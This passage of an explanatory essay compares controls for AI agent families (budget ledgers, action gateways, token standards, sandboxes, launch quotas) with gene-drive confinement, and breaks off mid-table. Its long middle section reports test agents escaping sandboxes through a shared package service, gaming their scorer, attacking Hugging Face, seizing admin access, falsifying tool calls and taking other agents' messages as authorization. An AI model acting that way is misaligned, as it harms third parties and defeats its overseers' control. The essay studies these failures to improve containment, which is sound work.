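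Giving each child a smaller limit than its parent's may not stop the total from growing either. Suppose the first agent has a limit of 100 units, and every agent launches five children and gives each half its own limit. The first five children hold 250 units between them, the next 25 hold 625 and the last 125 hold 1,562.5. If each agent has $b$ children and gives each a share $s$ of its limit, the total grows with each generation whenever $bs > 1$. With five children, each share must be no more than a fifth to keep the total from growing.

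Narrowing fails in a different way in the secrets case. The parent may have had permission to read secrets and to send out reports, on condition that no report contained a secret. If one child receives the first permission and another receives the second, each holds less than the parent did, as the rule requires, but neither child's list of permissions includes the condition.

### Dividing the allowance

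Under conservation of authority, delegation moves authority from one agent to another without copying it. Zhu and Wang enforce this with a ledger outside the agents, which records every grant, every active agent and everything spent. A broker stands between the agents and the services they use, and checks each request against the ledger.

When an agent splits into two or more successors, the ledger subtracts past spending from the agent's grant and checks that the successors' shares add up to no more than the remainder. It then retires the parent and activates the successors in one step. Applied to the 100-unit grant, the rule might work like this:

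| Event | Spent so far | Unspent, by active agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parent receives its grant | 0 | Parent 100 | 100 |
| The parent spends 25 | 25 | Parent 75 | 100 |
| The parent splits into A and B | 25 | A 40, B 35 | 100 |
| A spends 10 | 35 | A 30, B 35 | 100 |
| A splits into C and D | 35 | C 15, D 15, B 35 | 100 |

If $c$ is the amount the whole family has spent, $b_g$ the amount that active agent $g$ has left and $B$ the original grant, the ledger guarantees that

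$$c + \sum_g b_g \le B.$$

The change has to happen in one step because a crash between two steps could leave the parent active alongside its successors, with 75 units available twice. To test this, Zhu and Wang killed the program at 16 points while one agent was replacing another. The ledger recovered to the complete earlier state 12 times and to the complete later state four times, so it never left both agents active or both inactive.

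Retiring the parent makes sense when a new version replaces an old one, but it is awkward for an ordinary subagent, whose parent waits for the result and then carries on. *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) describes a better fit for that case, in which the ledger deducts the child's allowance from the parent's before registering the child. A parent with 75 units that gives a child 40 can still spend 35.

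Conserving authority limits the total but not the number of agents that share it. A parent could divide 100 units among 100 children, so a cap on generations is a separate control.

For the secrets case, Zhu and Wang propose that a permission describe a complete action, including what the data is, where it came from and where it is going. The second successor could then send a secret only if a single grant allowed that secret to go to that address. The broker would have to determine where the data came from, which is hard once a model has paraphrased it. Their prototype uses simple labels instead, and none of the test cases they list has one agent passing a secret to another. Conservation therefore solves the spending problem convincingly, but it solves the secrets problem only in theory.

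### Forbidding combinations of actions

Muruaga addresses the secrets problem more directly, with a rule called composition closure. A gateway outside the model records the types of action agents have taken during a session and blocks any action that would complete a forbidden combination. For example, if reading confidential files and sending external email are a forbidden pair, then once any agent reads a confidential file, no agent in the session can send external email. Longer forbidden sequences block indirect leaks, such as copying the secret into a new document before sending it.

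Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence of actions can produce a forbidden outcome if the list of forbidden combinations is complete and stays fixed during the session, and if the gateway handles requests one at a time. Completeness is the hardest condition to guarantee. On InjecAgent, a public set of prompt-injection attacks, a complete list stopped all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded.

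In another test, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, so the result did not depend on whether the model resisted the attack. The gateway stopped every attempt to send data out. A separate check on whether each action fitted the user's task cut the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of manipulation, such as adding false calendar entries, from 90.5% to 12.1%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used the same type of action as the user's task, so the gateway could not distinguish them from legitimate actions.

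This protection lowered the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed human approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve them. The gateway may also block a harmless email after one agent reads a confidential file, unless the user declared at the start that the task required both reading the file and sending the email.

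An attacker can also read the secret in one session and send it in the next. Muruaga's gateway doesn't prevent this because it keeps a separate history for each session. A persistent agent that a scheduler later starts in its own session could get past the gateway in the same way.

Muruaga's agents also have budgets, and a child inherits its parent's past spending as well as its limit. But the accompanying proof compares each agent only with its parent, so it does not rule out two siblings each receiving everything the parent had left. A gateway that kept one counter for the whole session would close this gap. Zhu and Wang's ledger, which counts what siblings spend, therefore complements Muruaga's gateway, which records their actions.

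### Restored versions and self-approval

Suppose an agent has spent 90 of the 100 units in its budget when a faulty update forces its operator to restore last week's version. If the restored version also gets back last week's balance, it can spend the same units again. An agent that could trigger its own restoration could do this repeatedly.

Zhu and Wang therefore separate an agent's code from its authority. The ledger treats a restored version as a new successor with the old code, a new identity and whatever allowance remains. In their tests, the successor of an agent that had spent 90 tokens could use only the remaining 10, and restoring an old version did not bring back spent allowance. To get more, the agent needs a new grant from outside the family. Even then, a separate ceiling limits how much authority the family can hold at one time.

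New versions also need approval before the ledger activates them. An agent that could approve its own successor could approve one with its safety checks removed. Requiring several approvals would not help if the agent could launch the reviewers itself. The ledger therefore rejects an approval if the same party controls both the reviewer and whoever proposed the new version.

This rule depends on an accurate register of who controls whom. The prototype uses a fixed list of declared controllers and does not verify that a caller is who it claims to be. It also doesn't evaluate the evidence behind an approval, so a careless reviewer's approval counts as much as a thorough reviewer's.

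### How strong is the evidence for the ledger?

Zhu and Wang wrote 32 test cases and decided in advance that 14 should be allowed and 18 refused. Most concern changes to an agent's code, model, memory rules or controls. Eight concern succession, including a grant copied to two siblings, an old version that tries to reuse its permissions and an agent that approves itself. The researchers sent every case to the ledger by two routes, and all 64 replays matched the expected decisions. They also altered 28 records to break a rule and recalculated the checksums to hide the changes. A separately written checker rejected all 28 altered records and accepted the records of all 64 replays.

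They also ran the cases through simplified versions of other rules:

| Rule | Correct decisions out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Permission lasts as long as the session | 14 |
| Any change to the agent cancels its permission | 18 |
| Revoking a grant also cancels grants that depend on it | 23 |
| Each successor must stay within its parent's limit | 29 |
| Full ledger | 32 |

The rule that fails in the opening example scores as high as 29 mostly because of the choice of cases, only a few of which test what siblings can do together or what descendants keep after a change. Zhu and Wang wrote both the rules and the cases, so the ledger's perfect score shows that the program follows its rules, but not that it would withstand an attacker.

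They also connected the ledger to two public systems for self-modifying agents, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine, using one new version from each. In both tests, the ledger activated the new version and refused requests from the old one. The researchers' own software wrote the change for the Darwin Gödel Machine, so that test did not involve an agent evolving by itself.

The ledger's proofs cover every possible sequence of events, but they depend on ten assumptions. The most important is that every consequential action passes through a broker that checks it. If an agent can also pay with a card number saved in a browser, the ledger will show the family staying within 100 units while the real total rises. The ledger also depends on a complete family tree, reliable identities and accurate descriptions of what each action does.

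Unregistered children are a limited problem because they would not raise the total allowance. A child that an agent starts with an ordinary command, as in Palisade's experiments, would have no allowance of its own, so the broker would refuse its requests. If the child used its parent's credentials, anything it used would count against the parent's allowance.

### Checking permission at the moment of use

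A credential can record that at noon an agent had permission to spend 40 units, but not what happens afterwards, such as purchases by a sibling agent or the user changing their mind. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, argues that systems must therefore check permission when an agent acts, not only when it receives a credential or starts a session. Programmers call the underlying fault a gap between time of check and time of use.

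Bucci and colleagues require every delegation to narrow the scope of authority, and the failures they want to prevent include grants that combine to allow more than any single grant does. They also warn against banning further delegation, because agents and people would then share credentials, giving each of them more access than the job needs. They say a system should normally refuse an action if it cannot confirm that the action is currently permitted, but they allow exceptions, such as emergency access, that the designers have explicitly justified.

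Zhu and Wang's broker goes further than a check just before the action. It checks the request and deducts the cost in a single step, so two siblings cannot both spend the same last 10 units. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) also proposes deciding each request from the current state of the delegations, but a current record of who holds which permission can protect a budget only if it also includes spending.

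Bucci and colleagues want the system to check whether the person behind the agent can still direct or stop it, and whether the original purpose still exists. Neither a ledger nor a gateway provides this. A ledger may show that 40 units remain, but not that the user bought the item in a shop an hour ago. The draft sets out requirements but does not say who would decide that a user had become unable to give instructions.

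### What existing token standards support

OAuth is a widely used set of standards for giving a program limited access to an account or service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) lets a program exchange one token for another, for example to pass a task to a second program. The new token can have a narrower scope but doesn't have to. The exchange normally leaves the original token valid and creates no close link between the two. If each token had a 100-unit limit and services counted spending separately for each one, a parent agent and two subagents could spend 300 units in total.

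A token can also list the agents through which the authority passed, but a service must base its decision on the current holder and the token's main contents, and treat earlier holders as information only. The standard also lacks common rules for preserving and validating this history over several exchanges, as Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. They propose such rules, and Hassan (2026), in *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents*, proposes a scheme in which each grant narrows the one before and the service checks every link. Both proposals are still drafts.

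UCAN, a specification for delegating limited permissions, requires each grant in a chain to carry the same permissions as the one before it or fewer. The service must validate the whole chain of grants before it carries out a request, so a single expired grant blocks the action. However, UCAN's rules apply to each request separately. A rule could limit each payment to 100 units, but ten payments of 100 would all pass because the policy language has no running total.

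Schrock's draft is the only one of these specifications that sets out a shared budget. Schrock writes, "A signed token alone cannot enforce a shared budget across replicas". Every copy of a token looks equally valid, and none records what has been spent using the others. Schrock therefore combines the token with a shared store that reserves money before each action and records the result. If nobody can establish whether a payment went through, the money stays deducted. The draft is experimental and comes from one company, so developers who want to enforce a shared budget today will mostly have to build the store themselves.

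### The objections to a central ledger

A central ledger could slow agents down, because it must handle requests against the same allowance one at a time. But in Muruaga's measurements, 99% of checks took no more than 0.24 milliseconds on an idle laptop processor, excluding network delays and any wait for a remote database. Only agents that draw on the same allowance need to share a ledger, so one company's agents don't have to wait for another's. A queue is more likely if thousands of agents share one allowance.

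Sharing a ledger between companies is harder because, in the camera lens example, the assistant's company and the research company would both have to trust one store. Schrock accepts that deployments without a shared store can guarantee only a separate limit for each program. The assistant's company could instead deduct the $5 research budget from its own ledger and let the research company manage that amount. The overall limit still holds as long as the research company keeps honest accounts, but money may go unspent there while agents elsewhere run out.

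The ledger is also a single point of failure. If it goes down and the broker refuses everything, honest agents stop too. Schrock accepts this loss as safer than letting agents spend the same money twice. Backup copies reduce the risk of an outage, but if their balances differ, agents can again spend the same money twice. A smaller weakness in Zhu and Wang's prototype is that an agent can't take new actions while its replacement is pending, and no timer cancels a replacement that never finishes. An attacker who took over the ledger could do much more damage by giving any agent any permission, and the proofs assume this does not happen.

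For payments and access to company accounts, these drawbacks seem worth accepting, because an outage is usually easier to recover from than a leaked customer database. For low-risk work such as reading public pages, a simple limit on each agent may be enough.

The objection that the ledger governs only registered actions is harder to answer. A company can put its payment system and email behind a broker, but an agent with a command line and an open internet connection can act in ways that nobody thought to register. So can a replica on a captured machine. The ledger can limit such agents only if something else, usually a sandbox, stops them from bypassing the broker.

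## What keeps agents inside their boundaries?

Sandboxes are meant to stop agents from bypassing a ledger or gateway, but they can fail. In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched all of these agents itself and meant each to work alone, but they could find one another through a service they shared.

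### Separate sandboxes, one shared service

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. Its test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve hidden data called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. It left out some of the safeguards it uses for customers to see the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model trained to be persistent. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

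The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Each agent had its own sandbox, but all of them installed software from the same package service inside OpenAI's network. The service did not separate its users' activity, so an agent could see what others were installing.

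Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another came from that set. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some began to examine the package service. Late on 8 July, one agent used it to leave a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on this improvised message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

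The agents worked out within hours what their flags must be. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. After that, they put much of their work into fooling the scorer, and their search for clues led them to Hugging Face. On 10 July, an agent found and shared login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet. The next day, agents got into the company's servers. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board joined in, and about 700 took part overall. They ran commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. A few agents refused, and one of them reasoned that the attack was "clearly unethical".

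The attack gained the agents nothing, because they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag.

The accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. If so, protecting the answers better would not have removed the motive.

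### An unplanned hierarchy

About ten hours after the message board began, its founder heard from a new agent that had the same task and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent the new agent its notes and left the research to it. The new agent reasoned that it should find a way to delegate and "not own everything". It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. Most of that work concerned the scorer. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face.

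Agents often treated messages from other agents as permission. One agent paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them. Another agent, which also had no authority to approve this, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent continued, reasoning that "GO authorization" had arrived.

A record of launches, like the delegation records described earlier, would have listed these agents as unrelated, because the hierarchy existed only in their messages. Since no agent was another's parent, scope narrowing would not have applied and cascade revocation would have failed. Withdrawing the coordinator's permissions would have left the permissions of every agent that worked for it in place.

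### The clean-up that failed

Agents had already used an earlier version of the package service in the same way. On 12 May, during training, one left a note asking whether anyone had a missing file. Later that month, an internal team at OpenAI saw one agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents using the service as a message board, but advised that the run did not need to stop.

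On 4 July, the agents' heavy use brought the service down. OpenAI then discovered that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. Staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known routes. They brought a rebuilt version online on 6 July, and the rebuild also erased the messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Testing resumed on 7 July. By the following afternoon, agents were communicating through the new version by a different method.

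The repair fixed particular flaws, but the agents still shared one service. It also could not undo what the research model had learned. OpenAI had trained that model while the earlier message board existed, and a later review of training found rare cases in which agents improvised ways to communicate and training reinforced this. A model with that tendency was likely to look for a new channel once the old one was gone.

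On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left in the service and used them to regain administrator control. Agents also took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters that day. A security alert then led OpenAI to stop the tests, eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July. OpenAI's responders disabled 311 sections of the package service that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything running on the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version and shut it down too.

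### OpenAI's explanation and remedies

OpenAI identifies four kinds of behaviour that contributed to the incident and is changing how it trains its models in response:

| Behaviour | In July | Change to training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, or earning a high score in an unintended way | Agents tried to pass without solving their tasks | Grade how an agent did a task as well as the result |
| Persistence on seemingly impossible tasks | Agents rarely gave up and tried riskier methods | Reward agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely |
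| Unauthorised communication | Agents with different tasks shared tools and discoveries | Train and test agents on messages from unverified channels |
| Adopting other agents' goals | Agents followed instructions from agents with no authority | Teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions |

OpenAI also trains its models to work together through an approved tool, and believes this training led to the unauthorised communication. The third and fourth changes therefore have to teach a model when not to cooperate, without making it a poor collaborator in ordinary work.

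The missing safeguards also mattered. In preliminary experiments after the incident, using the harness and instructions from OpenAI's products could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI was also not running its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It made that estimate in hindsight, and the 27 June alert shows that staff can receive a warning and still let a run continue.

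OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It expects staff to pause a run if they receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI has also removed the package service from its research sandboxes and is moving risky work into virtual machines, with separately enforced network limits at the sandbox and around the whole cluster.

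### How much the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited their investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the first message board in May and the attack on OpenAI's own cluster. Their remit also excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and of OpenAI's planned remedies. They could not run the research model themselves.

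Wijk and colleagues disclose that OpenAI could also redact anything not already public and allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. They state that, apart from the redactions they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, they kept in mind that a harsh experience might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

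The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often managed large trees of subagents. Those agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. The number of messages is probably more reliable than the account of why agents sent them, which depends more on the analysts' judgement.

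At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, also contained tool calls that agents had falsified. Every example the investigators found was a small and obvious test, but subtler falsifications would have been harder to spot. But OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both statements can be true only if those logs are separate from the transcripts the investigators received.

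### Should containment rest on behaviour or on reach?

OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before July. Such tests show what agents have done, but an agent with more time, a harder task or help from another agent may behave differently. The alternative is to work out everything an agent could reach and block whatever it should not reach. Takashita (2026) argues for this approach in *Reachability, Not Observation* and measures what a single inspection can miss.

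Suppose that a company wants to keep machines A and B apart from machines C and D, on a network whose links alternate between two patterns:

| Step | Working links | Links between the two pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A–B and C–D | 0 |
| 2 | A–C and B–D | 2 |

An inspector who looks at step 1 finds no link between the pairs and blocks nothing. An agent on A can then move to B at step 1 and to D at step 2. Takashita calls the number of crossing links at one moment the instantaneous cut, which here is 0 or 2. The temporal cut counts every different link that crosses at any time during a period $W$. If $E_t$ is the set of links working at time $t$, the temporal cut is

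$$\left|\bigcup_{t\in W}\{e\in E_t : e \text{ crosses the boundary}\}\right|.$$

In the example, the company must block two links to keep the pairs apart permanently. In a simulated network of 16,384 machines that cycles through 14 patterns, an inspector sees no crossing links 93% of the time, but permanent separation requires blocking 8,192 links. Watching for half the cycle gives the inspector a 50% chance of seeing a crossing link.

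These gaps are large because Takashita chose a network designed to change constantly. On the real Internet, at most about twice as many links crossed a boundary at some point over two years as on a typical day, not counting growth in the network. A recent map is therefore a reasonable guide to direct links in ordinary networks.

OpenAI's package service raises a different problem, because its links were always there. A map would have shown no direct link between any two sandboxes, only a link from each sandbox to the service. But if 1,200 agents can leave messages in one service, the number of pairs that can communicate is

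$$\frac{1{,}200 \times 1{,}199}{2} = 719{,}400.$$

If each agent has its own copy of the service and the copies aren't connected, no agent can reach another through it. A reachability check therefore has to follow whole paths, not just count the links that cross the sandbox boundary.

Takashita tested such a check on a trading application whose AI component must not be able to place orders or alter certain records. The check found all eight holes planted in the code by following every path it could trace. An older check, which searched for forbidden names, found two. But when Takashita ran the path check on another program, it first reported three dangerous routes when there were eleven, because it did not recognise some of the ways that program passed messages. Takashita wrote both programs as well as the check, so outsiders may find more gaps.

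No map could have listed the unknown flaws that the July agents exploited. A designer can allow for such flaws by assuming that any service an agent can use may give it access to everything the service can reach. An agent that can send requests to a package service with internet access would then be treated as having internet access too. The drawback is that many useful tools then count as giving too much access. When Takashita had a coding agent list its own tools, five of ten kinds of effect, including starting processes and reaching the network, were still available through the command line after every tool named for them was removed. This was one session, and the agent did the classification itself, but it illustrates why a list of banned tools is a weak boundary.

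What an agent can reach seems the better basis for its boundary, because it doesn't depend on the agent behaving as it did in earlier tests or on its logs being accurate. Monitoring is still necessary to catch anything missing from the map of what the agent can reach.

### Quotas on launches and computing power

A quota limits how much an agent can do, whether it stays inside its boundary or crosses it. The simplest quota limits launches. In Takashita's model, each agent tries to launch $b$ others and the harness approves each attempt with probability $p$, so an agent has $bp$ children on average. As with replicas, the population tends to grow if this average exceeds 1. With eight attempts per agent, the threshold is an approval rate of one in eight. When agents averaged 1.1 children, 21% of simulated populations reached 100,000 agents, even though the harness refused about 86% of requests.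 No population reached that size when the average was 0.9.

Refusing most requests is therefore not enough, and Takashita recommends limiting the total number of launches. With an average of two children per agent, about 90% of populations reached 100,000 agents without a limit, and none could with a limit of 4,096 launches. But staying below 100,000 agents is little evidence of safety, because about 700 were enough for the attack on Hugging Face. A sensible limit depends on how much damage that many agents could do.

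A limit enforced by the harness's delegation tool can miss subagents started with an ordinary command, as in Palisade's experiments. An operating system can instead limit the total number of processes in a sandbox, however they were started. But the number of processes is a poor measure of the number of agents, because compiling software can start hundreds of processes and a single process can run several agents. A quota on model calls is harder to avoid because every agent needs the model for each step, but it doesn't limit a replica that runs its own copy of the weights.

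A quota on launches by agents would have made no difference in July, because OpenAI launched them all itself. Limits on computing might have helped more, because OpenAI found that the longer it let agents reason, the more likely they were to join the message board. But the agents got around their individual budgets by working together. The founder of the message board passed its research to an agent with more budget, and agents near the end of their own budgets ran risky experiments to help others. Similarly, the siblings in Zhu and Wang's example each stayed within a limit but together exceeded it.

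A quota on writing to the package service would also have been useful. An agent that only installs software has little reason to write there, yet the main message board accumulated about 1.2 million entries, mostly file fragments.

### Independent barriers in gene drive laboratories

Gene drive researchers have long had to plan for barriers to fail, because a few escaped animals might be enough to start spreading the drive in the wild. *Safeguarding gene drive experiments in the laboratory* (Akbari, Bellen and colleagues, 2015) recommended that every laboratory use at least two stringent kinds of confinement whenever possible. Physical confinement uses barriers such as a secure insectary. Ecological confinement means working in a place where escaped animals could not survive or find mates. Molecular confinement changes the drive itself. Researchers can put its essential components in separate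 places in the genome, so that the drive does not copy all of them together, or aim it at an artificial DNA sequence that wild animals lack.

Laboratories have combined these safeguards in different ways. The mosquitoes in *A CRISPR-Cas9 Gene Drive System Targeting Female Reproduction in the Malaria Mosquito* lived behind at least six doors in London, where the climate would kill any that escaped. The fruit flies in *Fitness effects of CRISPR endonucleases in Drosophila melanogaster populations* lived in a secure laboratory at Cornell University and carried a drive that could not copy itself in wild flies.

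Akbari and colleagues argue that these methods have independent weaknesses, so their benefits multiply. If each of two barriers fails 1% of the time and the failures are unrelated, both fail together once in 10,000 times. But if half of each barrier's failures have a shared cause that defeats both, the joint failure rate rises to about 0.5%, about 50 times as high. A mosquito on a researcher's coat could pass through all six doors in London, so the doors are best counted as one kind of barrier, separate from the climate, which would still kill the mosquito.

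The two-barrier rule is harder to follow in practice. *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool* points out that malaria mosquitoes need further testing in African laboratories, where the climate no longer acts as a barrier to escape. Some laboratories also use one safeguard as a reason to relax another. In *Assessment of a Split Homing Based Gene Drive for Efficient Knockout*, researchers in San Diego kept complete drives in a high-security room but kept drives with separated components in a more basic one. *Containment Practices for Arthropods Modified with Engineered Transgenes Capable of Gene Drive* (2022) cites a survey in which 61% of biosafety professionals considered the existing guidance inadequate for these decisions. Some research groups had adopted stricter rules than the guidance recommended, while others did not meet its basic standards.

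Safeguards don't have to spoil an experiment. Champer, Lee and colleagues (2019) showed in *Molecular safeguarding of CRISPR gene drive experiments* that gene drives with separated components or artificial targets performed much like standard ones. OpenAI had a similar choice about safeguards in July. Measuring hacking ability may require turning off a filter that blocks hacking, but it doesn't require giving thousands of agents the same package service.

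### Do two sandboxes that share a service count as independent?

Two sandboxes that share a service are independent only for failures that cannot spread through that service. If an agent crashes its own sandbox, the other is unaffected. But if the service lets agents exchange messages, or an agent takes control of it, both sandboxes fail together, and the second adds little protection.

Other shared parts can make controls less independent too. Before July, many of OpenAI's sandboxes used the same credential for the package service. On 19 July, the secrets that agents read from OpenAI's systems included credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool, so the same attack could reach both a barrier and the means of detecting its failure. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents it watches may also share their faults. OpenAI now calls for several independent controls on prevention,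 detection and response. Its two layers of network limits are a step towards this, but they are independent only if no single key, administrator account or software flaw can open both.

Independence is also harder to achieve against agents than against insects. A mosquito does not examine the doors, and it cannot tell other mosquitoes which one is open. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a particular flaw. If they search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is

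$$1 - 0.999^{1{,}200} \approx 70\%.$$

If the agents share a message board, one agent's discovery can soon help all 1,200 instead of only the agent that made it. A failure rate measured with one agent in one sandbox is therefore a poor guide to the rate among thousands that share a service.

The nearest equivalent to a molecular safeguard is to keep something the agent needs, such as its model's weights, out of its reach. The July agents attacked computers elsewhere but still ran on OpenAI's machines. Early on 12 July, many of their runs ended at once, for reasons the investigators could not establish. The attack lost its main coordinators as a result and began to wind down. Copies of the agents running on captured servers would have continued after those runs ended.

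## Can the number of generations be limited, as in a daisy-chain gene drive?

Another way to contain a family of agents is to limit how many generations it can have. Biologists have designed a gene drive with such a limit, the daisy-chain drive, which spreads for a while, loses its parts one after another and stops. Many agent systems already count down generations in a similar way, but this doesn't limit the size of each generation, and it works only while something outside the agents keeps count.

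### How a daisy chain runs down

A standard homing drive carries everything it needs to copy itself. A daisy-chain drive spreads the components over several places in the genome, ideally on separate chromosomes. *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations* (Noble, Min and colleagues, 2019) models a three-part version. Part C makes the cell copy part B, and B makes it copy part A, which carries the trait people want to spread. Nothing makes the cell copy C, so C passes to offspring like an ordinary gene. Esvelt and Gemmell describe the parts as a kind of genetic fuel that the drive uses up over the generations.

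Suppose that a founder has two copies of each part, that copying never fails and that every descendant mates with a wild animal. The share of descendants carrying each part is then:

| Generation | C | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 7/8 |

All the founder's offspring inherit one copy of each part. In their reproductive cells, C causes the copying of B, and B causes the copying of A, so every grandchild inherits B and A, but only half inherit C. The grandchildren without C cannot copy B, so only half of their offspring receive B, but all of them receive A because their parent had B. In the fourth generation, some descendants lack A too.

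After the first generation, each birth gives a line a one-in-two chance of losing the earliest part it still has. A descendant still carries A if its line has lost no more than two parts. After $k$ such births, the share that carries A is

$$\frac{1 + k + k(k-1)/2}{2^{k}}.$$

If every descendant leaves two offspring, the founder has 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, and 92 of them carry A. With a standard drive all 1,024 would carry it, and with an ordinary gene only two would. The chain gives the trait a large but temporary advantage.

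### How local would it be?

In a real population, carriers also mate with one another, copying sometimes fails and the trait usually lowers its carriers' fitness. In Noble and colleagues' model, a release equal to 2% of the population spread A to almost every animal when copying succeeded 95% of the time and the trait lowered fitness by 8%. When copying succeeded only 60% of the time, the same release failed, but a release of 15% worked. Longer chains were more powerful. With six or seven parts, 95% copying success and a 10% reduction in fitness, a release of only 1% took A above 99% in fewer than 20 generations.

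The researchers also simulated five populations in a row, with 1% migration between neighbours, and released a three-part chain in the first. Element A reached nearly every animal there, about 80% in the second population, about 20% in the third and almost none in the last two. A standard drive took over all five. A peak of 80% in the neighbouring population is hardly local spread, and Noble and colleagues accept that a daisy chain alone cannot keep engineered genes from crossing a border. They suggest following it with a threshold drive, which would remove the genes wherever they are in the minority.

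Verkuijl, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Daisy-chain gene drives*, found much less spillover. In their model of two linked populations, a three-part chain peaked at about 94% in the target population and 11% in its neighbour. They assumed that B and C each reduced their carriers' fitness by 5%, whereas Noble and colleagues assumed 0.01%, which probably explains part of the difference.

A daisy chain is also sensitive to small faults. When a standard drive fails to cut a chromosome, it may succeed in the next generation, but a daisy chain keeps losing parts in the meantime. When Verkuijl and colleagues lowered the cutting rate from 100% to 85%, the standard drive was only delayed, while the peak for one version of the daisy chain fell from 94% to 80%. They conclude that researchers would need to know a drive's efficiency very precisely before a release, because small errors could make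 it spread much less or much more than planned.

### The daisy necklace

Noble and colleagues' main safety concern is a genetic accident that would make the chain self-sustaining. Its parts contain similar stretches of DNA that code for guide RNAs, the molecules that direct CRISPR to its target. Chromosomes sometimes recombine, or exchange material, where their sequences match. If C's guide, which makes the cell copy B, moved into A, then A and B would drive each other. This loop, or "daisy necklace", would no longer need C and could spread as far as a standard drive.

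Their remedy is to make the sequences different enough that such an exchange is unlikely. They designed dozens of guide variants and tested them in human cells, where 15 worked about as well as the usual guide. That is enough for a chain of up to five parts with four guides in each driving part. The test did not show that a chain built from these guides would stay stable in a large population of animals.

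Laboratories have built the simplest version, a two-part chain better known as a split drive. The evidence for longer chains is still mostly mathematical. In 2022, Verkuijl and colleagues knew of no published test over several generations. The design in *Modelling daisy quorum drive* (de Haas, Kläy and colleagues, 2024), which starts as a daisy chain and later turns into a threshold drive, was still a proposal.

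### A countdown for launches

The software equivalent is a right to launch agents that comes with a number. If $d$ is the number of further generations an agent may start, then

$$d_{\text{child}} \le d_{\text{parent}} - 1,$$

and an agent with $d = 0$ cannot launch anything. No agent may raise its own number or its parent's, so the right cannot be renewed from below.

Internet certificates have long used this kind of countdown. A secure website proves its identity with a certificate signed by a certificate authority, and that authority may have its own certificate from another authority. Under RFC 5280, the 2008 internet standard for these certificates, an authority's certificate can include a path length, the number of further authorities allowed below it. An authority with a path length of zero can certify websites but not other authorities.

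The browser, or other software that checks the chain, enforces the limit. It subtracts one for each authority on the way down and never accepts an increase, so a dishonest authority cannot extend the chain beyond its own limit. If an authority with a path length of 1 certifies another and writes 5 on its certificate, the browser treats the 5 as 0. This works only if the software checks the limit. In 2002, Microsoft disclosed that Windows did not check the part of a certificate that holds these limits, so the owner of an ordinary website certificate could issue a convincing one for somebody else's site.

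### Depth limits in today's agent systems

Most widely used agent systems limit depth, though the defaults differ and users can often change them:

| System | Default levels below the main agent | Default number active at once | Limit on total launches |
|---|---|---|---|
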